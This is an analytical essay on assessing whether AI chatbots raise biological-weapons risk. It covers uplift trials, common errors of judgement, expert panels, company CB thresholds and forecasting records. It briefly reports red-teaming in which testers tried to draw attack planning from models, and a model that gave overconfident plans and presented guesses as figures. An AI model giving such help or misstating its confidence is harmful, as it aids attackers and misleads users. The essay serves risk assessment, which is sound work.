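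That summary is also based on older models. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, which helps explain the delay. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in the trial. They think a new trial could find a larger effect. They may well be right, but they tested the quality of the models' advice, and we still don't know how much better novices would do with it.

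Anyone who cites the trial as showing "no uplift" but can't give both the confidence interval and the age of the models is probably relying on the headline.

### Ignoring what people could do without AI

A novice who grows human cells by following a chatbot's advice might have succeeded without it. In the trial, 69% of people with LLMs managed to grow cells, but so did 55% of people without them. The comparison supports crediting AI with about 14 percentage points, but someone who had watched only the LLM group might have credited it with the whole 69%.

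Companies' own tests are prone to this error. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful material out of a model, and the exercise often ends once they succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reports on red-teaming rarely include what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as web search. They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, and measuring uplift as

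U = HAI / H

where HAI is how well people do with AI and H is how well they do without it. A value of 1 means no uplift. Testing the AI alone shows whether people add anything or just pass on the model's answers.

If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign that AI has made something newly possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. This is sensible, but small studies will sometimes produce an infinite ratio by chance. Even if none of 76 people in a control group completed a task, the true success rate without AI could be nearly 4%.

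Another error is to dismiss the risk because everything a chatbot knows is already on the internet. The magazine Transformer reports that early scepticism about AI and biological weapons depended on this argument. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the magazine that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information from one question and trying to find the pieces yourself. Information can be public and still be out of reach for a person who doesn't know what to search for. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot closes that gap by giving similar people the same time and tools, but giving only some of them the AI.

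The right comparison depends on the decision. To learn how much risk AI has added in total, researchers need a group without any AI, which is getting harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in the internet group still reported sometimes using AI tools to study. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what people can already do with the models on the market, which it can't learn from a large uplift over plain web search.

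### Treating one barrier as decisive

A biological attack takes many steps, and people often treat one of them as decisive. Sceptics tend to choose laboratory skill. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the hard part is carrying out instructions, not finding them, because biologists learn to do this through years of practice and failure under a mentor. If that is the main obstacle, AI can't contribute much for now. In the essay's full title, Olvera calls tacit knowledge "the missing factor" in assessments of biological risk from AI. It is certainly one factor, but the trial gives some reason to doubt that it explains everything.

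More than half of the novices without LLMs taught themselves to grow cells, which is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, and many failed because they used the wrong materials or method. Their failures first looked like a lack of practical skill because Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez and colleagues later checked the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Of the 60 people who had requested any materials, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from LLMs. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

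The success rate for the practical work was therefore up to 41%, about double the rate based on the original count. It might have been lower if everyone had got the plan right, since the people who chose the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice clearly contributed to the failures, and newer models may correct it without anyone's practical skills improving.

People who are alarmed about AI tend to treat knowledge as the decisive barrier and assume that attacks will follow once a chatbot can supply it. This overlooks the fact that an attacker also needs a motive. The trial can't support the assumption, because Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

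People make the same mistake about defences. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, and recommends several layers of protection. A company that says its filters solve the problem is treating them as the only layer that matters, and so is a critic who says that a way round them makes an attack inevitable.

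Phrases such as "the real bottleneck" are a good sign that someone is treating a single barrier as decisive. One way to check is to ask what would still stop an attacker if that barrier were gone, and who could already get past it as it stands.

Judges who list several barriers can still err by treating them as unrelated. In the trial, people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core tasks. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about four people across both groups would have managed both. Nine did, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at each. Multiplying the separate success rates would have made the full set of tasks look more than twice as hard as it was.

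### Confusing a large increase with a high probability

Many readers would wrongly conclude from a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI that an attack was likely. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25% of novices completing the core tasks with LLMs and 5% without them. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The fivefold uplift roughly doubled the median forecast but left it below 1%.

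This can be consistent if the multiple applies to only part of the risk. Suppose that 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% came from novices whose success depends on help of this kind, and the other 0.2 points came from accidents, states and trained groups. Multiplying the novices' part by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives 0.7%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but anyone who applies a multiple measured in novices to the whole risk assumes that novices account for all of it.

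Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 times the accuracy can also be mistaken for near mastery, but novices with LLMs still got 72% of the VCT questions wrong. Readers given a multiple without a starting rate should ask for the two rates behind it. Parry and colleagues' result, for example, is easier to judge when stated as a rise from 3 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000.

A low probability can justify expensive precautions when the possible harm is large, so people who dismiss 0.7% as too small to worry about make the reverse mistake. If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the extra 0.4 percentage points would amount to 400 expected deaths a year, and the worst outbreaks could kill far more.

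### Mixing up tools and hazards

*Silicon meets DNA* also reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, AI models of genomes, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. The scientists used specialised design tools, had the expertise and laboratories to test the results, and made viruses that attack *E. coli*. Their work is evidence of what skilled people can design, but provides little evidence of what novices can do. Someone who knows AI mainly through chatbots might mistake it for evidence that ChatGPT could help anyone design a dangerous virus.

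The Active Site trial tested chatbots with novices, so it doesn't show that biological design tools are safe. METR warns in its post that studying whether AI helps expert teams with new designs will be much harder, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Researchers therefore know less about this danger, and a lack of alarming results about it shouldn't reassure anyone.

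People also mistake evidence about one kind of hazard for evidence about another. Companies and governments often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together as "CBRN". Vaccaro and colleagues describe a test in which Google asked specialists to assess its models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about CBRN risks. An alarming result for the whole category could come from the chemistry questions alone. A toxic chemical harms the people it reaches, but a transmissible disease can spread from those people to others, so showing that a chatbot can answer questions about poisons does not show that it could help cause a pandemic.

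The important division is between agents that spread from person to person and agents that don't, which isn't always the division between biology and chemistry. Toxins come from living things but don't multiply in their victims or spread between people. The anthrax in the 2001 letters was alive, but anthrax doesn't normally spread between people either. The five deaths in that attack are therefore a poor guide to how many people a contagious disease could kill. Anyone who uses them to show that biological attacks are small is making the same error, but in the direction of underestimating the risk.

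When a claim mentions only "AI" and "bioweapons", it helps to write down which tool it concerns, who was using it and whether the hazard can spread between people. If the source doesn't make these details clear, the claim is too vague to support an estimate.

### Trusting summaries

Even careful summaries of this research can contain mistakes. A literature review posted on an online forum in May 2026 correctly reports the Active Site trial's number of participants and pooled estimate, but states that no group was able to complete all the core tasks. Nine people completed them, five of them without an LLM. A reader who relied on the review would wrongly conclude that no novice could do the work, with or without AI.

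Some smaller errors concern how studies are described. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the laboratory trial and the computer-based study, describes the trial's 153 participants as undergraduates, but about a fifth were not. Its title also calls both studies randomised trials. In the computer-based study, the ten participants without technical backgrounds switched between working with and without LLMs in a fixed order, so chance didn't decide which tasks they did with help. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls the Active Site trial the first randomised trial of AI's help to novices in a laboratory, but researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had already run one with ten participants, too few to settle much.

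None of these errors would change a decision alone, but they tend to spread because later writers often work from summaries. It usually takes only a few minutes to find the original table and check how many people were in each group and how many succeeded. Reporting those counts, such as "four of 77 and five of 76", makes the result harder to distort than reporting "no significant uplift".

Sometimes the original paper needs checking too. Hong and colleagues' paper did not report that 27 people had used the wrong materials, which Rodriguez and colleagues discovered when they read the notebooks. Hong and colleagues also describe their results in two ways. In the paper, the LLM group did better at 21 of 22 steps, while in Active Site's plain-language account the figure is 16 of 17. They may have divided the tasks differently, and both counts favour the LLM group, but someone who found the figures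 in separate summaries could easily think they came from two studies.

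## What domain experts know and where their knowledge stops

Domain experts can avoid many of the errors that non-experts make, but usually only on the part of the risk they work on, and nobody works on all of it. For example, someone who has spent years growing viruses is unlikely to mistake a good test score for laboratory skill. Anyone commissioning a judgement therefore needs to know what to ask each expert and which answers to trust most.

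### Which field can answer which question

| Question | Who can best answer it | What they are less able to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is the laboratory work? | Virologists and other laboratory scientists | How people without their training would manage |
| What can biological design tools produce? | Protein engineers and computational biologists | Whether anyone would use a design to cause harm |
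| How far would a disease spread, and how many people would it kill? | Epidemiologists and public-health specialists | Whether an attacker could produce it |
| Who wants to carry out such an attack? | Terrorism researchers and intelligence analysts | How much an AI system would help them |
| What will AI systems be able to do, and when? | AI researchers and forecasters | Whether abilities shown in tests carry over to laboratories |

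Biosecurity specialists study several of these questions. They are often the best people to ask how the answers fit together, though on any single question they may know less than someone who works on it every day.

Even a large expert committee may assess only part of a risk. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a committee report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed what biological design tools can do. For a full risk assessment, it referred readers to a framework the Academies published in 2018. That framework has four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far defences could limit the harm. The report's technical findings mostly concern the first factor, although a reader could easily mistake them for a verdict on the whole risk.

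Experts on attackers' intentions are probably the hardest to find. David Manheim told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. The magazine adds that those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources. Virologists cannot count the people who want to carry out an attack and lack only the skill.

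### How much instructions can teach

Experts have argued for years about how much laboratory work a person can learn from written instructions and how much depends on tacit knowledge, which comes with practice.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and studied several other programmes to find out why states with money, staff and access to the scientific literature had so much trouble developing biological weapons. Even the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, struggled to repeat at one site what its scientists had achieved at another. She attributes such failures partly to a lack of hands-on skill and partly to how the work was organised. Scientists depended on colleagues who already knew how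 to make a process work, and secrecy kept those colleagues apart. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), similarly argue that having the documents does not make someone able to do the work.

People on this side of the debate often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, premises and scientifically trained members. Its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and it later killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus is not as simple as people imagine. Experiments often fail, and scientists need experience to work out why and fix the problem.

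The opposing argument is that each of these obstacles is shrinking. Companies sell kits and services for work that used to require a specialist, so customers don't have to master every step themselves. According to the same article, some laboratory toolkits cost a few hundred dollars, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major AI models could reliably write relevant scientific protocols. Unlike a printed protocol, a chatbot can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong.

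In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey go furthest in arguing that safety assessments give false reassurance when based on the assumption that tacit knowledge will stop an attacker. The cases they examined include a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemistry to build a bomb, and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. They used these cases to list what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that an LLM can put those things into words. They then questioned three chatbots from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate.

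The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person can teach himself difficult chemistry. It doesn't show how often people fail, because those who give up rarely become known. Work with living cells and viruses can also go wrong in ways that work with chemicals doesn't. The chatbot test is more direct evidence about AI, but it measured only the quality of the advice.

The failures of state programmes are good evidence that money and documents aren't enough for a large programme, but weaker evidence about what one capable person could do now. Those programmes were trying to build weapons on a military scale, which requires far more organisation than a small project does, and nobody in any of the historical cases had an AI system to consult.

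"Tacit knowledge" also covers several skills, and AI should affect them differently. A chatbot can't practise a hand movement for anyone, although the novices who taught themselves to grow cells suggest that some manual skills are quick to learn. An LLM may be able to provide much of the help people would otherwise get from a mentor in working out why an experiment failed. A chatbot's advice probably helps least with running a team in secret, which depends on trust and management. Two experts who disagree about tacit knowledge may be thinking of different skills, so it helps to ask each for an example.

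Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models could settle part of this dispute. If beginners still did no better with much more accurate advice, that would support the view that practice is the main barrier. A large improvement would support Brent and McKelvey's argument.

### Two assessments from 2025

The National Academies and RAND both published assessments of AI and biology in 2025. They studied different kinds of AI, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The Academies' committee studied specialised design tools, found that none available could create a new virus from scratch, and recommended monitoring for changes. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, studied general chatbots and concluded that existing models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

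The committee considered three design tasks of increasing difficulty. It found that existing tools could design toxins, but it expected the toxins' harm to stay local. Tools might predict some features linked to disease severity, but there was too little data to train them well, and those features depend on many interacting parts. The committee knew of no tool that could design a virus from scratch and no dataset that could train one.

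A non-expert who hears that AI can predict protein structures may expect it to design whole viruses soon. Protein engineers and computational biologists are most useful here, because they will ask what data the AI would be trained on. AlphaFold was trained on experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins, which scientists had collected in a standard format in a public database. Most other biological data are scattered and inconsistent. The committee therefore recommended treating new datasets as an early sign of new abilities. Officials can watch for such datasets without predicting how capable AI will become.

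Protein engineers also know that a computed design is unproven until someone makes and tests it. The committee considered physical production a significant barrier and found that design tools don't necessarily lower it. Brent and McKelvey think a chatbot can talk someone through much of that work. These assessments conflict, but both could be mostly right if chatbots help people with known agents more than design tools help them create new ones.

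A committee had to agree on the wording of the National Academies report, which tends to make such reports cautious, while Brent and McKelvey wrote as two authors in a RAND series meant for individual perspectives. One committee member wrote in the newsletter The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was "neither so dire nor so utopian". The National Academies report notes "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of design tools. Its reassuring findings describe what the tools of early 2025 could do, but there were few studies of how a malicious person might use them.

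Both assessments have aged. Brent and McKelvey's three chatbots are now about two years old, and the committee's finding on viruses needs qualifying because scientists have since used AI to produce new ones. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) presents this as a reason to build several layers of defence while there is still time. The new viruses, bacteriophages designed with the Evo models, don't show that a tool could design a virus that spreads between people. However, the committee advised the US government to decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment, and one of its examples was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". It is debatable whether the Evo models do so "predictably", but they come close enough to justify a new assessment.

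### When experience leads to good judgement

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as firefighters, whose quick decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition is met. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, often without noticing where their skill ends.

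Virologists repeat similar laboratory procedures many times and often learn within days or weeks whether they worked, so a virologist's hunch that a plan will fail is worth taking seriously. Protein engineers get feedback too, but only on designs that someone makes and tests. Their experience of modifying familiar proteins is a less reliable guide to a design unlike anything in nature.

Epidemiologists can check short-term forecasts against new case counts during an outbreak. But large epidemics are infrequent and differ from each other, and how people and governments respond affects how many die. Their judgements about next month's cases of a known disease therefore deserve more trust than their judgements about a disease nobody has seen.

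Terrorism researchers have the worst conditions for learning. Biological attacks are rare and many abandoned plans never become public, so an analyst could misjudge attackers' interest in biological weapons for a whole career without finding out. AI researchers get rapid feedback because new models appear every few months, but a pattern they learned from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

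Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. A terrorism researcher who lacks reliable intuition still knows facts that outsiders don't, such as which groups have considered biological weapons and why they chose something else. It makes sense to ask this researcher for the cases and the reasoning, and to give much less weight to a probability given without explanation.

### Why experts misjudge beginners

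Even virologists lack some feedback that matters for judging biological risk from AI. They see how trained colleagues and supervised students perform, but rarely see a complete beginner working alone with a chatbot.

Pamela Hinds showed in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999) that experience can make people worse at predicting how beginners will do. She asked people with different levels of experience how long beginners would need to complete tasks on a mobile phone. The experts predicted less than 15 minutes, but the beginners took about 30. People with moderate experience came closer than the experts. Techniques meant to make the experts' predictions more realistic had little effect.

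If virologists make the same error, they will overestimate what beginners can do with AI and so exaggerate this part of the risk. Someone might expect the opposite from experts who stress how hard their work is. But using a phone is very different from growing a virus, and a scientist who trains new students every year regularly sees how beginners fail. Virologists' predictions of the Active Site trial's result are a more direct test. For now, it seems sensible to include recent graduates and teachers of practical courses when the question is about beginners.

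Expertise can also distort tests of the AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes exercises in which people tried to use the model to plan catastrophic attacks. The model gave optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others left them in their plans. Anthropic's science fellows found they needed their subject knowledge to ask useful questions. An expert who gets a sound plan from a chatbot has therefore contributed to it, perhaps without realising how much, and a beginner asking about the same subject might get a much worse one.

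### How AI companies use experts' judgements

AI companies use experts' judgements to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic publishes a detailed account of how it does this and applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
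- CB-2 covers models that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on summaries of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area missed. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses would prevent the model from replacing a scarce expert.

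Mythos 5.1 performed similarly on novel weapons, and its *System Card* gives more detail about the grading. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model gave nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. A 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it gave rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the three chemists gave the model a 3 and the third gave it a 0, and none of the specialists gave it a 4.

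With so few chemists, replacing one could change the apparent result. They may have disagreed because their scenarios differed, because some questioned the model better than others, or because some used the scale more strictly. The scores alone don't show which.

Another exercise, however, found only a small advantage for specialists. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with experts in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the LLM.

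Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge. This looks close to what CB-2 describes, but the teams were writing a defensive plan and nobody had to make it work. Every team also had access to the model, so there was no comparison group.

A controlled trial would be more informative. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed only one of seven companies, Anthropic, as having run one. The list evidently left out OpenAI's 2024 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, with or without Claude, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A trial with groups that small can reliably detect only large differences. Some models get no human testing. Anthropic used only automated tests for Claude Haiku 5.5, released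 in October 2026, because it is less capable than the company's leading models.

Outsiders can check only some of this work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision depends heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent organisation to verify its conclusion about chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to assess other risks. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they worked from the same published evidence and couldn't inspect the rest.

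The threshold can change. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The current version requires the model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Replacing an expert sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Comparing an old finding with a new one therefore requires checking which definition each used.

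### What "cannot rule out" means

Companies usually announce these decisions without giving a probability. In its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave only one reason, that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help. OpenAI and Google gave similar reasons for their new precautions that year, according to Hindustan Times.

"Cannot rule out" describes a decision rule. Suppose a company adds safeguards unless it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. It then cannot rule out any model with more than a 5% chance of being above it, so the public would read the same announcement about a model with a 10% chance and one with a 90% chance. Companies don't generally publish the confidence level they require, so outsiders can't convert the phrase into a number. Even if they could, the number would be the probability that the model has a certain ability, which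 is very different from the probability of an attack.

Anthropic similarly wrote in 2026 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. It treats its leading models as if they do, so "reached CB-1" describes a cautious assumption.

In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for models it released in June 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It didn't treat them as having crossed the threshold just because it was unsure, but it did add broader safeguards that restrict access to some biology research, and it kept these for Opus 5.5. A decision-maker who knows only that Opus 5.5 is "below CB-2" won't know about the doubt or the extra safeguards. Anthropic could make its judgments easier to use by also publishing each expert's probability that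 the model crosses the threshold.

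## How experts and forecasters did when their predictions could be checked

The experts who test models for AI companies rarely attach probabilities to their verdicts, so nobody can score them. Other researchers have collected probabilities from experts since at least 2005. Some of those forecasts can now be checked, but many are about events that haven't happened yet. When two groups give different probabilities for such an event, the difference shows only that they disagree.

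### Attacks that did not come

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) contains one of the earliest sets of numerical forecasts. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, wrote to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security and received 85 replies, some from former US defence secretaries. He asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

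The median answer was 10% for five years and 20% for ten years. The means were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some people gave very high answers. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, 32 put the risk at 40% or more, including four who put it at 97% or more. Three put it below 4%.

*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of the biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks Lugar asked about had happened by the time it was written. The clear outcome helps because the question was vague. Lugar didn't define "major" or "numerous", and it is hard to say whether a repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, would have counted.

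The four experts who were almost certain of an attack were clearly far too gloomy, but a decade without one is only weak evidence against a forecast of 20%, which implies an 80% chance of no attack. A reader who in 2005 thought forecasts of 20% and 2% equally likely to be right should, ten years later, have favoured the lower one by only 55 to 45. Booker and colleagues got a similarly small change when they adjusted the panel's ten-year nuclear forecasts for the absence of an attack. The average fell from 29.2% to 23.2%.

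Booker and colleagues go further and conclude that good predictors would nearly all have kept their five-year answers below 10%, because four quiet five-year periods would have passed by 2025. That conclusion is too strong, because the experts forecast only the first of those periods. Even if their answers had applied to all four, a constant risk of 15% per period would leave a 52% chance of four quiet periods in a row, according to the paper's own table, and a risk of 55% would leave a 4% chance. The quiet years therefore count heavily against the most pessimistic answers but very little against the typical ones.

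Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. He chose people whose opinions he respected, and he wanted more attention for non-proliferation. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing the survey ignore his warning. Some also repeat a figure that no respondent gave. Lugar never asked the panel for the combined risk of an attack with some weapon of mass destruction, but he wrote that it was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. Twenty years later, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) described the 50% as the experts' estimate.

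Booker and colleagues could not work out where Lugar's two figures came from. The figures most likely came from the medians for the four kinds of attack, which combine to give 48% over five years and 67% over ten if the attacks are treated as independent. Lugar pointed out that the risks are not independent. If they tend to rise and fall together, the combined risk is lower, which would explain his phrase "as high as".

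In December 2008, a US commission judged that terrorists were more likely than not to use a weapon of mass destruction before the end of 2013, and more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009, *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*). Most people would say that the forecast failed, but its wording left room to claim success. In 2013 US prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law applies the term to ordinary bombs, although the commission obviously meant something else.

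In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. They argued that weighing the security risks of biological research requires first assessing how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security, an assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty". The study's ten-year period ended in August 2025, and no mass-casualty biological attack is known to have occurred during it.

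Together with Lugar's window, that makes about two consecutive quiet decades. A constant risk of 50% per decade would produce two quiet decades 25% of the time, compared with 64% for a risk of 20% and 96% for a risk of 2%. A reader who thought 20% and 2% equally likely in 2005 should now favour 2% by 60 to 40. This evidence helps somewhat, but it is not enough to base a policy on. It also comes from before capable AI, when the obstacles to an attack may have been different.

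### Disagreements with no outcome yet

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about disasters up to 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. Williams and the institute describe the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median forecasts for engineered pathogens were:

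| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills at least 10% of people within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' forecast is about four times as high as the superforecasters' for the catastrophe and 100 times as high for extinction. Dividing the second row by the first gives the implied chance that such a catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in 80 for the superforecasters and one in three for the experts. This is a rough reading, because medians from a group don't have to fit together like one person's beliefs. But it suggests that the two groups disagree less about whether such a catastrophe will happen than about whether it would cause extinction.

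Nobody can say which group is right, and if the extinction forecast came true, nobody would survive to check it. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved quickly, and Williams leaves open whether that skill carries over to questions about 2100. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, so they expected these experts to be more worried than others in their fields.

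The tournament's main purpose was persuasion, but participants had little chance to persuade each other on the questions in the table. The organisers feared that discussing how a pathogen could kill billions might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked for those probabilities in separate surveys without written reasons. On questions about particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to the ways a disaster could happen, or that the experts may have been thinking of a cause that nobody asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

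On the other questions, the forecasters had little history to work with, and in their written arguments they disagreed about what counted as a past case. Most counted only attacks that had caused the number of deaths in the question, which gave a starting rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. Others wanted to include failed attempts and suspected attacks. The forecasters also disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently deadly virus, and many doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is so hard to aim.

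Two of the tournament's biological questions, on malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, were due to resolve in 2024. They mainly test knowledge of public health and drug development, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of skill at predicting engineered pandemics. Some outcomes may also stay in dispute, such as whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, which people may never agree on, as with COVID-19. For the question on leaks, the tournament's organizers planned to ask a panel of experts how likely a laboratory origin was, and to count an outbreak as 0.3 of an event if the panel said 30%.

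Agreement between forecasters can't replace checking a forecast against what happened, either. Righetti modelled how much AI might add to the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. In one scenario, where AI both teaches laboratory skills and helps plan the attack, he estimated that the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without AI's help and 0.6% with it. This is close agreement for such an uncertain subject. But the reviewers were responding to his framework, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Righetti's own 90% range for the 1.0% estimate was also wide, from 0.15% to 13%.

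### A test result that came years early

The 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute produced a forecast that could be checked within months. The institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from top molecular biology laboratories and researchers from biosecurity think tanks. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other.

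The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how likely the epidemic would be given each one. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

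Most of the experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. Later models scored well above o3, so any reasonable definition of "matching" a team would put the date well before 2030. The institute thinks models had probably also gained another of the 13 abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

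The forecasts also suggest that the experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the test, which it did almost immediately. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes can't consistently think a pass is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The panel's figures are medians, which needn't obey this rule exactly.

Experts do not seem to have raised their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began working with Active Site in August 2025, months after o3's result, and their panel of 77 still gave a median of 0.3%. The two panels had different members and answered different questions, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Even so, a fivefold rise should have been visible if people had raised their estimates as the first panel said it would.

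Some of the later panel may not have known about o3's result. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than they had assumed, because a model had passed it and nothing terrible had followed. A conditional forecast records what people expect to think in a future situation, and they may think something else when it arrives. The 1.5% therefore indicates how seriously experts took the test in advance, and is not their present estimate of the risk.

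In the same study, the experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. When they assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median forecast rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards and that the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

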